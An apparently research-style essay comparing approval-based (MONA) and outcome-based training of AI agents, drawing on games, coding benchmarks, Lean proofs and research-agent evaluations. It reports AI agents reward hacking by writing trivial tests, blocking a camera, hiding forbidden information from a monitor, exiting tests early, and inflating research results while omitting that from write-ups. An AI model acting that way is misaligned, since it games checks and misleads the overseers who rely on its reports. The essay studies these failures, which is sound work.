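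In Go, the difference was larger. AlphaGo Zero's network was rated 3,055 without search, just below the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 with search. Without search, the network chose moves directly, so the comparison corresponds to the first and last columns of the chess table, though Elo figures from different games are not directly comparable.

All of these networks learned from game results or from a superhuman engine. They show that an agent can play well by judging one step at a time if its evaluator is very good, but not that a person could be that evaluator.

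The chess experiments also confirm that counting mistakes is a poor measure of strength. Ruoss and colleagues trained one small network to evaluate positions and another to copy Stockfish's moves. The two matched Stockfish's choice at similar rates, 58.5% and 56.7%, but the network that evaluated positions solved 77.5% of the puzzles, while the one that copied moves solved only 65.7%.

Better puzzle scores can also come with weaker play. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) gave a strong Leela network that plays without search several kinds of further training. Training on puzzles alone produced the study's largest tactical improvement but lowered the network's strength in actual play by about 260 Elo points. So we cannot use the grandmasters' scores on AlphaZero's puzzles to estimate how well a program trained on their ratings would play.

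The Stockfish-trained network sometimes failed to finish games it was winning easily, even without misjudging a move. In one position, it could have forced checkmate in three moves, but its scores did not distinguish this from other winning moves, and it chose one that needed five. Because it had no memory of its previous moves, it could then switch to another plan. Ruoss and colleagues observed that this sometimes led to draws or even losses, and they used Stockfish to break ties among winning moves. A rater who approves every sensible-looking step could cause the same problem in other tasks, unless the score also reflects how much closer each step brings the agent to finishing.

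### Moves that a weaker player can follow up

In MONA's most cautious design, the rater approves an action only if it would help the rater finish the task personally. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) built chess programs with a similar aim. They wanted a strong player whose positions a much weaker partner could take over at any moment. They point out that human players often adopt an engine's recommended move and then can't follow it up.

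They tested the programs in a team game. Before each move, a coin flip decided whether the strong or the weak member of the team played, and the two could not consult each other. The weak partner was Maia 1100, a network trained to imitate players at about the 20th percentile on the chess site Lichess. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela.

The best of the new programs considered who might make the next two moves and chose the move with the highest average chance of winning. Its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team, counting draws as half. The program's own moves were slightly worse than Leela's, giving up 1.37 percentage points of winning chances per move instead of 1.16. But its Maia partner gave up only 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for the Maia on Leela's team. Part of that difference came from the program setting traps for the opposing Maia rather than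 helping its partner.

The result reversed when the programs played Leela alone, in ordinary chess. The program that had led its team to 66.5% scored 14%. Choosing moves to suit a weak successor helps when the successor may take over, but it is a handicap when the strong player will finish the game. An agent trained under MONA's most cautious design would have the same handicap, because its rater scores every action as if the rater were about to take over.

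The size of the handicap is harder to judge from these figures. The program that scored 14% evaluated positions with a shallower search than Leela's, which would have weakened it anyway. A second program, retrained from Leela on team games, scored 12.5% against Leela in ordinary chess. When Hamade and colleagues trained a version only on Leela's moves from those games, it scored 36.5%. Much of the second program's weakness therefore came from learning the moves of Maia, a weak player, rather than from preparing for Maia to take over.

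A third program comes closer to showing how useful a weak rater's judgment is. It looked ahead using only Maia's move probabilities and evaluations. In the team game, it scored 56.5% in the strong player's seat, where Maia itself scored 7.5%, so looking ahead with a weak player's judgment worked much better there than playing like that player. In ordinary chess against Leela, though, the program scored only 0.5%.

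### An amateur's judgment in place of the game result

Filan proposed a direct test in the interview with Lindner. A developer would train a program like AlphaGo, but with a 5-dan amateur's value function as the approval signal, and measure how much stronger than the 5-dan the program became. A 5-dan is a good amateur, though far weaker than professionals and modern engines. Filan suggested using an online bot of that strength instead of a person, perhaps with some lookahead.

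Lindner called it a great proposal. Both thought someone outside a large company could do it, because open-source versions of AlphaGo exist, though the training would need a lot of computing power.

This test seems to have no published results as of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), reproduces and extends one of the MONA paper's small gridworld experiments but does not involve Go.

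The proposal doesn't specify whether the bot's "value function" is the bot's own evaluation of a position, errors included, or its actual chance of winning from that position, measured by letting the bot play it out many times. The second theorem covers only the actual chance of winning. Running both versions would separate weakness caused by the rater's mistakes from weakness caused by the rater's inability to follow up the best moves.

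The experiment would also need to limit how far ahead raters can look. Go programs can simulate the game perfectly, so a rater who looked far enough ahead would see the final result, and the experiment would become ordinary outcome-based training.

Results from the chess program that searched with Maia's judgment suggest that the agent would beat the 5-dan if it had some lookahead. Without lookahead, the outcome is less certain, because AlphaZero's and Leela's value networks produced much weaker play than the searching players whose chances they estimated. None of the chess evidence suggests that the agent would play nearly as well as the best engines.

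### Opponents and undo buttons

Mistakes are damaging in Go and chess because whatever one player loses, the other gains. A Go player who gives away two points cannot take the move back and can recover them only if the opponent also makes a mistake. A strong opponent can also look for positions that a program misjudges, as the programs trained to beat KataGo did, so even a rare error can decide most games.

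How much the same errors hurt a player may depend heavily on the opponent. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess against people, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more effectively. They also suggest that the gap may arise because people resign lost games while programs play on, or because the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

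Miłosz and colleagues add that such ratings come from fast online games, where ratings run well above those in over-the-board chess, and they avoid calling any of these networks a grandmaster. According to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the only reported games outside online blitz are five that a Leela network without search won against a player rated above 2100.

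Shah expected the restaurant-booking agent to be useful despite the odd wrong click on "Menu", because a booking website has a back button and isn't usually built to find the agent's weaknesses. To reduce such mistakes, he recommended showing the rater the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens, and having each rated step contain perhaps a hundred clicks instead of one. Another commenter suggested letting the rater undo an action after seeing its result. Shah took no position on how the agent would compare with one trained on outcomes.

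To see how much recovery from errors matters, suppose a task needs 20 correct steps and the agent gets each one wrong 10% of the time.

- If it can undo every mistake with one extra action, it needs about 24 actions on average and always finishes.
- If every mistake is fatal, it finishes only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).
- If one mistake in 20 is fatal and the agent can undo the rest, it finishes about 90% of the time.

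Players can't take back a move in competitive Go or chess, so applying an error rate measured in those games directly to a task where actions can be undone would exaggerate the damage.

Recovery requires the rater to recognize the mistake. Shah assumes a rater who has seen the agent open the menu by accident will not approve the same click again. That is reasonable for a lapse of attention, but if the rater believes the menu is the way to book a table, the agent will keep returning to it.

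### Actions that cannot be undone, and preparation that pays off late

Many computer tasks contain steps that can't be undone, such as sending an email, transferring money or deleting the only copy of a file. For these steps, the size of a rater's worst error matters more than the average, because a rater could approve a thousand clicks correctly and still do serious harm by approving one bad payment.

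Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step much smaller than one that could do unacceptable harm by itself. They concede that this could severely restrict a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. Their advice conflicts somewhat with Shah's preference for larger steps in ordinary computer use, since a block of a hundred clicks might include a payment. A developer could rate routine work in large blocks and require separate approval for irreversible actions, if the developer can identify them.

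Approval can also be too low for actions that only prepare for later ones. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, study this problem in automated science. Building a microscope reveals nothing about a cell, but it makes later observations possible. A system that chooses experiments by how much they will reveal in the next few steps gives building the microscope a score of zero, so it prefers any available measurement that reveals even a little.

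In the formal example, a system must find a hidden yes-or-no answer. It can use an easy test that is only slightly better than guessing, or it can build a precise instrument in several stages. If the instrument needs more stages than the system looks ahead, the system never starts building. A test that is right 51% of the time needs more than 3,000 repetitions to reach 95% confidence, while building an instrument in two stages and using it once might take as much effort as seven tests. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed lookahead, there are cases where the system uses arbitrarily many times the minimum effort.

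Hassoon and Dredze also ran a simulation in which the useful instrument took two stages to build. A selector that maximized information from the next step reached the goal in none of 100 simulated worlds, while a planner that accounted for what each instrument would make possible reached it in all 100, using less than a third of the allowed budget. They designed these worlds to expose the problem and do not claim that real research often contains such long chains.

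Despite its name, myopic optimization does not automatically have this weakness, because the rater can value preparation. For example, a scientist who knows what a microscope is for will approve the first stage of building one. The theorem would apply only to a rater who scored each step by the information it would immediately provide.

Raters can score preparation too low when they do not see what it is for. Suppose a research agent proposes to spend a month on an unfamiliar tool that will be useful only once a second tool has been built. A sensible rater may well reject the proposal. The score would then be too low by the full value of what the two tools make possible.

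Giving the agent a slightly longer horizon does not reliably solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues describe a variant of MONA that optimizes over several steps before relying on approval, and they expect it to make agents more capable in general. But they also construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a different path and ends with −91.

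Outcome-based training can reward preparatory steps that nobody understands, but only if the agent completes the whole chain and achieves the outcome at least once during training. Hassoon and Dredze show that random exploration does little to help their short-sighted selector when most of the things it could build are useless. An outcome-trained agent that must discover the same chain by trial and error faces a similar problem.

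## Clear win conditions and imperfect measures of success

An agent trained on outcomes learns only from what its developers measure at the end, even if it takes many preparatory steps to get there. In Go and chess, that measurement captures exactly what the developers want, but in most other tasks it leaves something out, and training can teach the agent to exploit the omission.

### What a win condition supplies

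Go programs often play under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a short formal ruleset by John Tromp and Bill Taylor. After both players pass, each gets a point for every intersection their stones occupy and every empty intersection that connects only to their stones. White receives a fixed bonus for moving second, and the higher total wins. In chess, a player wins by attacking the enemy king when no legal move can rescue it. A short program can determine the winner of either game without judging how well anyone played.

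A clear win condition helps outcome-based training in two ways. First, winning is the players' goal itself rather than a proxy for it. Second, no legal move can change this condition or the computer that applies it, so a program can win more often only by getting better at beating its opponents.

Even a formal rule can differ slightly from what people mean by it. Human Go players remove obviously doomed stones before counting, whereas Tromp-Taylor scoring counts every uncaptured stone. One attack that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo exploited this difference. The attacker scattered doomed stones through KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as if the game were settled, and Tromp-Taylor scoring gave the attacker the win. Farquhar and colleagues mention the video game StarCraft, where people may assume a limit on how many actions a program can take per minute, although the win condition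 includes none.

In many other tasks, the agent can interfere with the measurement. In the MONA paper's gridworld, the agent should push only one box into a hole. It earns a point for every box that goes in, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box falling in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and earn two points. By the designers' standard, the second box cancels the value of the first, so the true value is zero.

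An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while one trained with MONA learned to deliver one box. MONA training also corrected an agent that initially always blocked the camera. But the approval scores came from a policy that already behaved perfectly, so the experiment is better evidence about training on outcomes when the measurement can be corrupted than about what a real rater could achieve.

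### How a proxy enlarges the outcome shortfall

Suppose an agent handles customer complaints, and its developers reward it according to the share of complaints that customers do not reopen within a week. It could behave in three ways:

| Behavior | True value | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Send a stock reply | 40 | 45 |
| Find and fix the problem | 80 | 80 |
| Merge the complaint into another customer's ticket, so that nobody can reopen it | 5 | 98 |

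At first, the agent mostly sends stock replies, and its outcome shortfall is 40. Training then rewards it for fixing problems, because customers rarely reopen those tickets, and the shortfall drops to zero. So far the proxy has worked as intended. Then the agent happens to merge a ticket and scores higher than it ever did for a fix. Training makes merging more common until the agent does little else, and the shortfall rises to 75. Developers who look only at the measured score see steady progress from 45 to 80 to 98.

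The same reasoning gives a general limit. Write *V*(*b*) for the true value of a behavior *b* and *M*(*b*) for its measured score. Let *b*\* be the best behavior, and let *b̂* be the one with the highest measured score, which is what perfect outcome-based training would find. Because *M*(*b̂*) is at least as large as *M*(*b*\*),

*V*(*b*\*) − *V*(*b̂*) ≤ [*M*(*b̂*) − *V*(*b̂*)] + [*V*(*b*\*) − *M*(*b*\*)].

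The left side is the outcome shortfall. The first bracket is how much the measure overrates the behavior the agent learns, and the second is how much it underrates the best behavior. In the complaints example, the brackets are 93 and 0. In Go, they are both zero if *V* and *M* are both the chance of winning.

The measure's average accuracy does not appear in the formula. A measure can be right about nearly everything an untrained agent would try and still lead to a large shortfall, because training favors the actions it overrates. In Go, losing games eventually corrects the rating of an overrated move. An agent trained on a proxy gets that correction only when the failure lowers its proxy score. Merging tickets earns 98, so more experience makes the agent more confident that merging is right.

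### An agent that writes its own tests

The MONA paper's main coding experiment shows the whole sequence in a language model. The agent, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a short programming problem in plain English, such as checking whether a triangle is isosceles. In the first step, it writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the correct output. In the second, it writes a program to solve the problem.

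Another copy of Gemini rates the tests. A test gets full marks if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, but the instructions do not require the rater to check whether the tests cover the problem. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, up to one point, minus a penalty for length. The rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much as the program's reward.

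Farquhar and colleagues trained one agent with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, using the same rewards for both. Only ordinary training gave the test-writing step credit for the program's later reward. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated both kinds of training with ten random seeds. They estimated true value by running the finished programs on high-quality tests that did not affect the rewards.

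The outcome-trained agent scored higher on the reward it was trained on but lower on the separate tests, so the gap in this experiment is negative.

At first, both agents made obvious mistakes, such as returning the larger of two numbers when the problem called for the smaller. After 300 to 400 training steps, both made fewer of these mistakes, but the outcome-trained agent had begun to write narrower tests. One problem was to capitalize the first and last letters of every word in a text. The outcome-trained agent tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested sentences.

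By about 500 steps, the outcome-trained agent was openly exploiting the reward. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the numbers 1 to 5 already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, which passed all ten tests, while the MONA agent's program sorted the list. Later, the outcome-trained agent settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same constant.

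Filan asked Lindner why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since ten copies of one correct test should get full marks for correctness and are the easiest tests to write. Lindner replied that MONA doesn't push the agent towards trivial tests, because the agent gets no credit in the first step for making the second one easier. He also thought the rating model favoured fuller tests, which wasn't intended, and probably treated ten identical ones as odd. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

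Filan worried that this makes the result depend on what the model tends to try first and on the rater's unstated tastes. Lindner thought those tastes were realistic, since a person with only a rough idea of good testing would also find ten identical tests odd. If so, a rater can discourage a trick without recognizing it, as long as preparing for it looks slightly worse than ordinary work. The same rater scored both agents, but its mild preference was not enough to stop the outcome-trained one, which stood to gain far more from passing its own tests.

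MONA did not solve every problem. An agent can write sensible tests and then a program with a special case for each one, which is a hack within a single step. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training, and that the length penalty was meant to discourage it. The penalty also favored programs that did nothing over programs that solved the problem. Returning a list unchanged instead of sorting it saved eight characters, which was worth 0.016 points.

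The experiment is also not a pure comparison of approval and outcomes, because even the MONA agent learned from results in the second step, where both agents' rewards came from running their programs against tests. The agents differed in whether those results could influence the first step, in which each agent defined its own measure of success.

In another of the paper's tasks, an agent decides whether to accept loan applications, and the information the designers want it to use is enough for 70% accuracy. The outcome-trained agent exceeded 70% by using information the designers didn't want it to use, even though a monitor penalized any mention of it. The MONA agent came close to 70%. The gap is positive if true value means accuracy alone, but negative if it includes obeying the restriction, which the researchers treated as part of the task.

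### Tasks chosen to be hackable

Farquhar and colleagues designed these tasks to make multi-step reward hacking likely so they could study it under controlled conditions. The results therefore show that the gap can be negative, but not how often it is. The researchers also deliberately kept good tests out of the rewards, though a developer who had such tests would normally use them. An agent trained on those tests might well have beaten both agents in the experiment.

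The researchers also lowered the model's starting performance. Gemini could already solve most of the problems, which would have left training with nothing to improve, so the prompt described the model as a "bad programmer" and told it to write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected what the model explored in ways that are hard to identify. Without the prompt, ordinary training still led to reward hacking. MONA still avoided it but taught the agent nothing new, so the MONA agent's only advantage was that it didn't get worse.

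They report one task where the expected hack did not appear. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each could afford to outbid the other in exactly half of them. Outcome-trained agents could have earned more by taking turns winning at a very low price. They experimented with this, sometimes by hiding information in their opening bids, but always returned to bidding up to their limits, as agents did under MONA. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training setup. A profitable exploit is harmful only if training finds and reinforces it.

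### Passing tests and getting code accepted

Software projects offer a better sample of ordinary work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, and an AI's solution counts as correct if the code passes a set of tests. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

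The maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written code that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency. To make this adjustment, METR also had them review 47 human-written contributions that the projects had accepted years earlier. They would have merged only 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. On average, the models' test scores were 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Without the adjustment, the difference was 35 points.

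Some rejections were about style or the project's coding standards. In more serious cases, the code broke something else or did not fix the problem. A measured score can also improve without much improvement in what people want. For example, Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on many issues that its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had failed, but maintainers would have accepted barely more of its work because much of the newly passing code was of poor quality. The next model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mostly in code quality.

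METR does not interpret the difference as a limit on the models' abilities. Each model had a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after feedback. Better prompting might also fix many of the defects. The maintainers lacked their projects' usual automated checks. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

Tests can also be too strict. In an analysis of flaws in coding benchmarks, OpenAI explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different but valid solution. Training on such tests would penalize good work, which corresponds to the second bracket in the formula above. Overly strict tests seem to be the smaller problem in SWE-bench Verified, whose creators screened it for unfair tests. When METR's maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests, they found a valid solution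 for only one of 27 issues.

METR's comparison measures how far the tests depart from expert judgment, but it does not show that models learned to exploit the difference during training. Other work from 2025 gives more direct evidence. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to exit before all the tests had run and still get credit. The trick was rare at first but became common. Separately, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, but in less than 1% on a larger set of other tasks. METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see the scoring code in the first set.

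The lack of a clear win condition also affects raters. The maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human contributions that their own projects had once accepted. Changed standards or the missing checks may explain some of those rejections, but the winner in Go doesn't depend on which referee counts the points. People who disagree about what good work is will also disagree about which steps lead to it, so the approval shortfall can grow too.

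For code like this, the outcome shortfall probably grows more. Maintainers could see bad style and broken features that the tests missed, and a rater could penalize these flaws during training. If so, Go and chess lead us to overestimate the gap for software work when developers train on tests alone. This conclusion is weaker when developers can use a better measure. For instance, they could reward an agent according to whether maintainers accept its finished code, which would still be outcome-based training but would give the agent much less to exploit.

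### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, the win condition can be as clear as in a game. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a language that a computer can check. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, so it rejects faulty arguments even when they are persuasive. An AI searching for a proof of a fixed statement succeeds when Lean accepts its proof, much as a chess player wins by checkmate.

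The checker has changed how experts treat AI-written proofs. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, now assumes by default that such proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic are correct because they come with Lean certificates, according to Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026). In November 2026, both companies published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions computers can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's proof.

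Proofs in ordinary prose still depend on expert judgment. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such answers are hard to verify without expert review. Mistakes can get through. OpenAI withdrew three papers in October over a sign error, according to Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*.

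Matrix multiplication shows how a clear win condition can prove expert opinion wrong. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the textbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, this cuts the multiplications from 1.07 billion to 282 million.

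The exponent of matrix multiplication cannot be lower than 2, because the answer contains *n*² numbers. By 2026, decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to eventually reach 2. In August 2026, *Matrix Multiplication*, an entry in an online collection of open problems, still gave 2 as the conjectured value. OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, in October, and on November 24 it released a proof that no method can do better. The proof refuted the conjecture that the exponent is 2, which *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) calls long-standing.

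OpenAI formalized its result for the exponent of matrix multiplication in Lean. Kasanmascheff recounts in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun had posted a preprint in September deriving an exponent of 2. Mathematicians can now use a checked proof to decide between two such claims before anyone fully understands the proof. In the past, the claims could have divided the field for years while specialists worked through the arguments.

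Even here, a checker measures only part of what mathematicians want, because it doesn't assess whether a theorem is important. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that an intermediate step in the matrix paper was a lower bound on the size of circuits that detect duplicates in a list. Researchers had been stuck on that problem since the early 1970s, and OpenAI had not presented the bound as a discovery, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. An agent rewarded only for accepted proofs would have no reason to point out such a result or make it readable.

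Someone also has to translate the question into Lean correctly. If the agent writes the formal statement itself, it could choose one that is easier to prove than a correct translation, just as the agent in the coding experiment wrote tests that were easy to pass. The checker would then certify a true theorem that doesn't answer the original question.

Experts agreed less about the exponent than the word "conjecture" suggests. In Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), Chris Umans of Caltech says he wants the exponent to be 2 "because it's beautiful", and admits that scientific thinking is hard to separate from wishful thinking on this question. In the same article, Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT recalls that when she asked Strassen whether 2 was possible, he said no five times.

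Other recent results have refuted some conjectures and confirmed others. OpenAI (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of its models disproved a central conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP confirmed a conjecture. As with famous Go moves, a few well-known refutations do not show how often mathematicians' expectations are wrong.

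A belief about the exponent is also different from a rating of an action. A rater in approval-based training would judge proposals such as "spend the next week trying to prove a lower bound". Someone who expected the answer to be 2 might reject that proposal as hopeless, or approve it because a failed attempt could reveal a better algorithm. Aaronson's reaction is closer to a rater's judgment. Kasanmascheff reports that the value 9/4 surprised Aaronson less than the prospect of proving any bound above 2. An expert with that view might have given the whole project a low score, whatever they believed about the true exponent.

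Individual steps could also have been hard to rate. The lower-bound proof begins with a network that sorts a list and looks for repeated entries, which has no obvious connection to multiplying matrices. It then shows that if matrices could be multiplied with an exponent below 9/4, many such networks could share so much work that the total would be impossibly small. An expert who saw only the first step might not have known its purpose, although the agent could have explained the plan. No one appears to have asked experts to rate the steps before the proof was complete.

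Strassen's discovery shows that acting on a false belief can be valuable. He reportedly began by trying to prove that multiplying two-by-two matrices requires eight multiplications, which is false. A rater who shared his belief would have approved the attempt, which led him to the method that uses seven.

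## Fully visible boards and hidden information

In Go and chess, the player, a rater and the program that scores the game all have access to the complete position, and no dice or hidden cards affect the result. Experts who misjudge a move therefore do so because they don't fully understand a position they can fully see.

In most other work, an agent can know things that its rater doesn't. Luck can also make a sound decision turn out badly or a poor one turn out well, and an action can do harm that nobody measures. These problems affect approval-based and outcome-based training differently.

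### When the rater sees less than the agent

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two runs of an agent and choose the one they think is better. The training procedure infers how much each run is worth from many such choices. In theory, this works if people see everything that happened and are more likely to choose a run the better it is. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people see only part of each run.

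In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer, and the rater reads a log of the results. The agent can add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the installation then fails, the log contains nothing about it, and the rater can't tell whether the agent hid an error or never tried to install the software.

Suppose the installation works half the time (all numbers here are invented). A working installation is worth 10 points, a failed one −5 and no attempt 0. Hiding errors subtracts 1 point because it makes later faults harder to find. Installing is then worth 2.5 points on average with errors visible and 1.5 with errors hidden.

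The rater gives 10 points whenever the software works. When the log is silent, the rater believes with probability *p* that the agent hid a failure, and gives the run −6*p*. The agent that hides errors averages 5 − 3*p*, while the open agent averages 2.5. Training therefore favors hiding errors unless *p* is above 5/6, so even a rater who is 80% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure would teach the agent to hide failures.

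Lang and colleagues tested their own version of this example with a simulated rater. The agent switched from hiding errors to installing openly at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

They also prove a more general result, for cases where the same events always look the same to the rater. For any way of behaving,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

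If the agent that looks best to a rater isn't the one that is best, it has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best agent, so it must make the rater overestimate it more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues call greater overestimation "deceptive inflation". They call reduced underestimation "overjustification", because the agent gives up real value to make sure it gets credit. For example, if a rater doubts that a silent log means success, the agent may print pages of output that the user doesn't want.

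A training procedure could try to correct for what the rater didn't see. In three of four simulated cases, this led to the best behavior where ordinary training had failed. But it requires knowing what raters believe when they read each log. Even that may not be enough, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the ratings can't be used to tell which the user would prefer.

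All this applies to people who rate completed runs, so it increases the outcome shortfall. When raters approve actions in advance, the agent has no incentive to hide a later error, because the log no longer affects its score. A rater who saw the proposed command might also ask why it would suppress errors.

Approval has a different weakness when the rater can't see the situation. The rater may have to rely on the agent's description of it, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to make its plan look good.

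A rater can also miss information that is in plain view. In the MONA paper's loan experiment, the agent was forbidden to use the applicant's nationality, which predicted repayment perfectly in the invented data. The agent summarized each application, then decided from the summary alone. When the researchers changed the nationalities in the applications, the outcome-trained agent's performance fell sharply, so its summaries must have included the information in a form the monitor didn't recognize.

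### AI agents' accounts of their own research

People often judge research, for example, from the agent's own account. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the published method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

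Both models made their work look better than it was. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Even if a method does nothing, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 standard deviations above a typical run on average. Transcripts show both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Both models also described their methods in detail without making clear that they did little or came from earlier work.

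Owen and Bye do not call the write-ups directly untrue and are unsure how much of this was intentional. Still, a rater who had only the write-ups would have rated the work too highly. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which removes some of the benefit of giving research to an AI. Giving the rater the scores would not have helped either, because the reruns had inflated them too.

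The test does not show what kind of training produced this behavior, but the behavior resembles one of Lang and colleagues' theoretical examples. In that example, an agent trained on what raters see learns to hide bad luck and reveal good luck, even when doing so has a downside.

Evaluators can have trouble scoring such behavior even when they can see it. METR tried to estimate the length of the software tasks Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a person. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, but a scorer who saw only which tasks had passed would have had no reason to question the higher figure.

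Raters who have worked on a research question themselves may be harder to mislead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, AI agents spent six days on the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' work. The agents had completed all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both results. They had already spent months or years on these questions, which few raters will have done.

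### Good decisions with bad results

In 1979, a backgammon program called BKG won a short match against the world champion, although it was the weaker player. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) cites an estimate by Bill Robertie, a former world champion, that BKG would have lost an average of 0.3 to 0.4 points a game to world-class players, where a point is the basic stake. Luck with the dice can easily outweigh that difference over a short match.

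People tend to read too much into single results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician recommended a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. The students knew the risk in both versions, so his death gave them no new information about whether recommending the operation was a good decision.

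The researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. A larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), tested 692 people and again found that results affected the ratings.

Baron and Hershey call this *outcome bias*. They also say that results are fair evidence about a decision when the decision maker knew things the judge did not, especially if the decision maker has a reason to deceive the judge. Both conditions can apply to an AI agent that describes its own work to a rater. Results are therefore more useful when information is hidden, even though chance makes each one less reliable.

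Suppose a rater can't tell whether a surgeon chose a sound operation with an 8% risk of death or a reckless one with a 16% risk, and considers the two equally likely. The patient's death would raise the probability that the choice was reckless to 67%, while survival, which is far more likely, would lower it only to 48%.

Outcome-based training has a similar flaw on any single run, since it rewards lucky decisions and penalizes unlucky ones. Over enough runs, good and bad luck cancel out, as long as the agent can't influence which results count. Luck therefore slows training but doesn't necessarily teach the agent the wrong thing. A rater who scores actions before the outcome is known can't be swayed by luck, but can still misjudge the odds.

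### Harm that nobody measures

Collecting more results does not help if they all leave out the same harm. Suppose an agent buys materials for a factory. One supplier would save the factory $100,000 a year. Another would save $120,000 but dump waste that costs local residents $50,000. The factory's accounts include only the savings, so outcome-based training rewards the agent for choosing the second supplier, although the first is worth $30,000 more once the residents' losses are counted.

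A rater who knew that the cheaper supplier dumped its waste could reject that supplier in advance, even if nobody measured the damage. The same is true of harm that appears after the measurement ends, such as when a shortcut in a program makes next year's changes harder. A rater who didn't know about the dumping would approve the cheaper supplier, and the two agents would make the same mistake.

A proxy can fail by leaving some harm unmeasured. Go has no equivalent, because every effect of a move that matters to the result stays on the board.

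### Backgammon openings

Backgammon is somewhere between chess and most real work. Both players see the whole board, but dice determine which moves they can make, so a good move can still lead to a loss. As in chess, the rules determine who has won.

Nearly all backgammon experts used to play the 1 in an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by "slotting", which means placing a single checker on a valuable point where the opponent might hit it and send it back. TD-Gammon, Tesauro's program that learned from games against itself, rated it better to "split" the two rearmost checkers. Robertie published the program's analysis in 1992, a few top players tried the split and won tournaments with it, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

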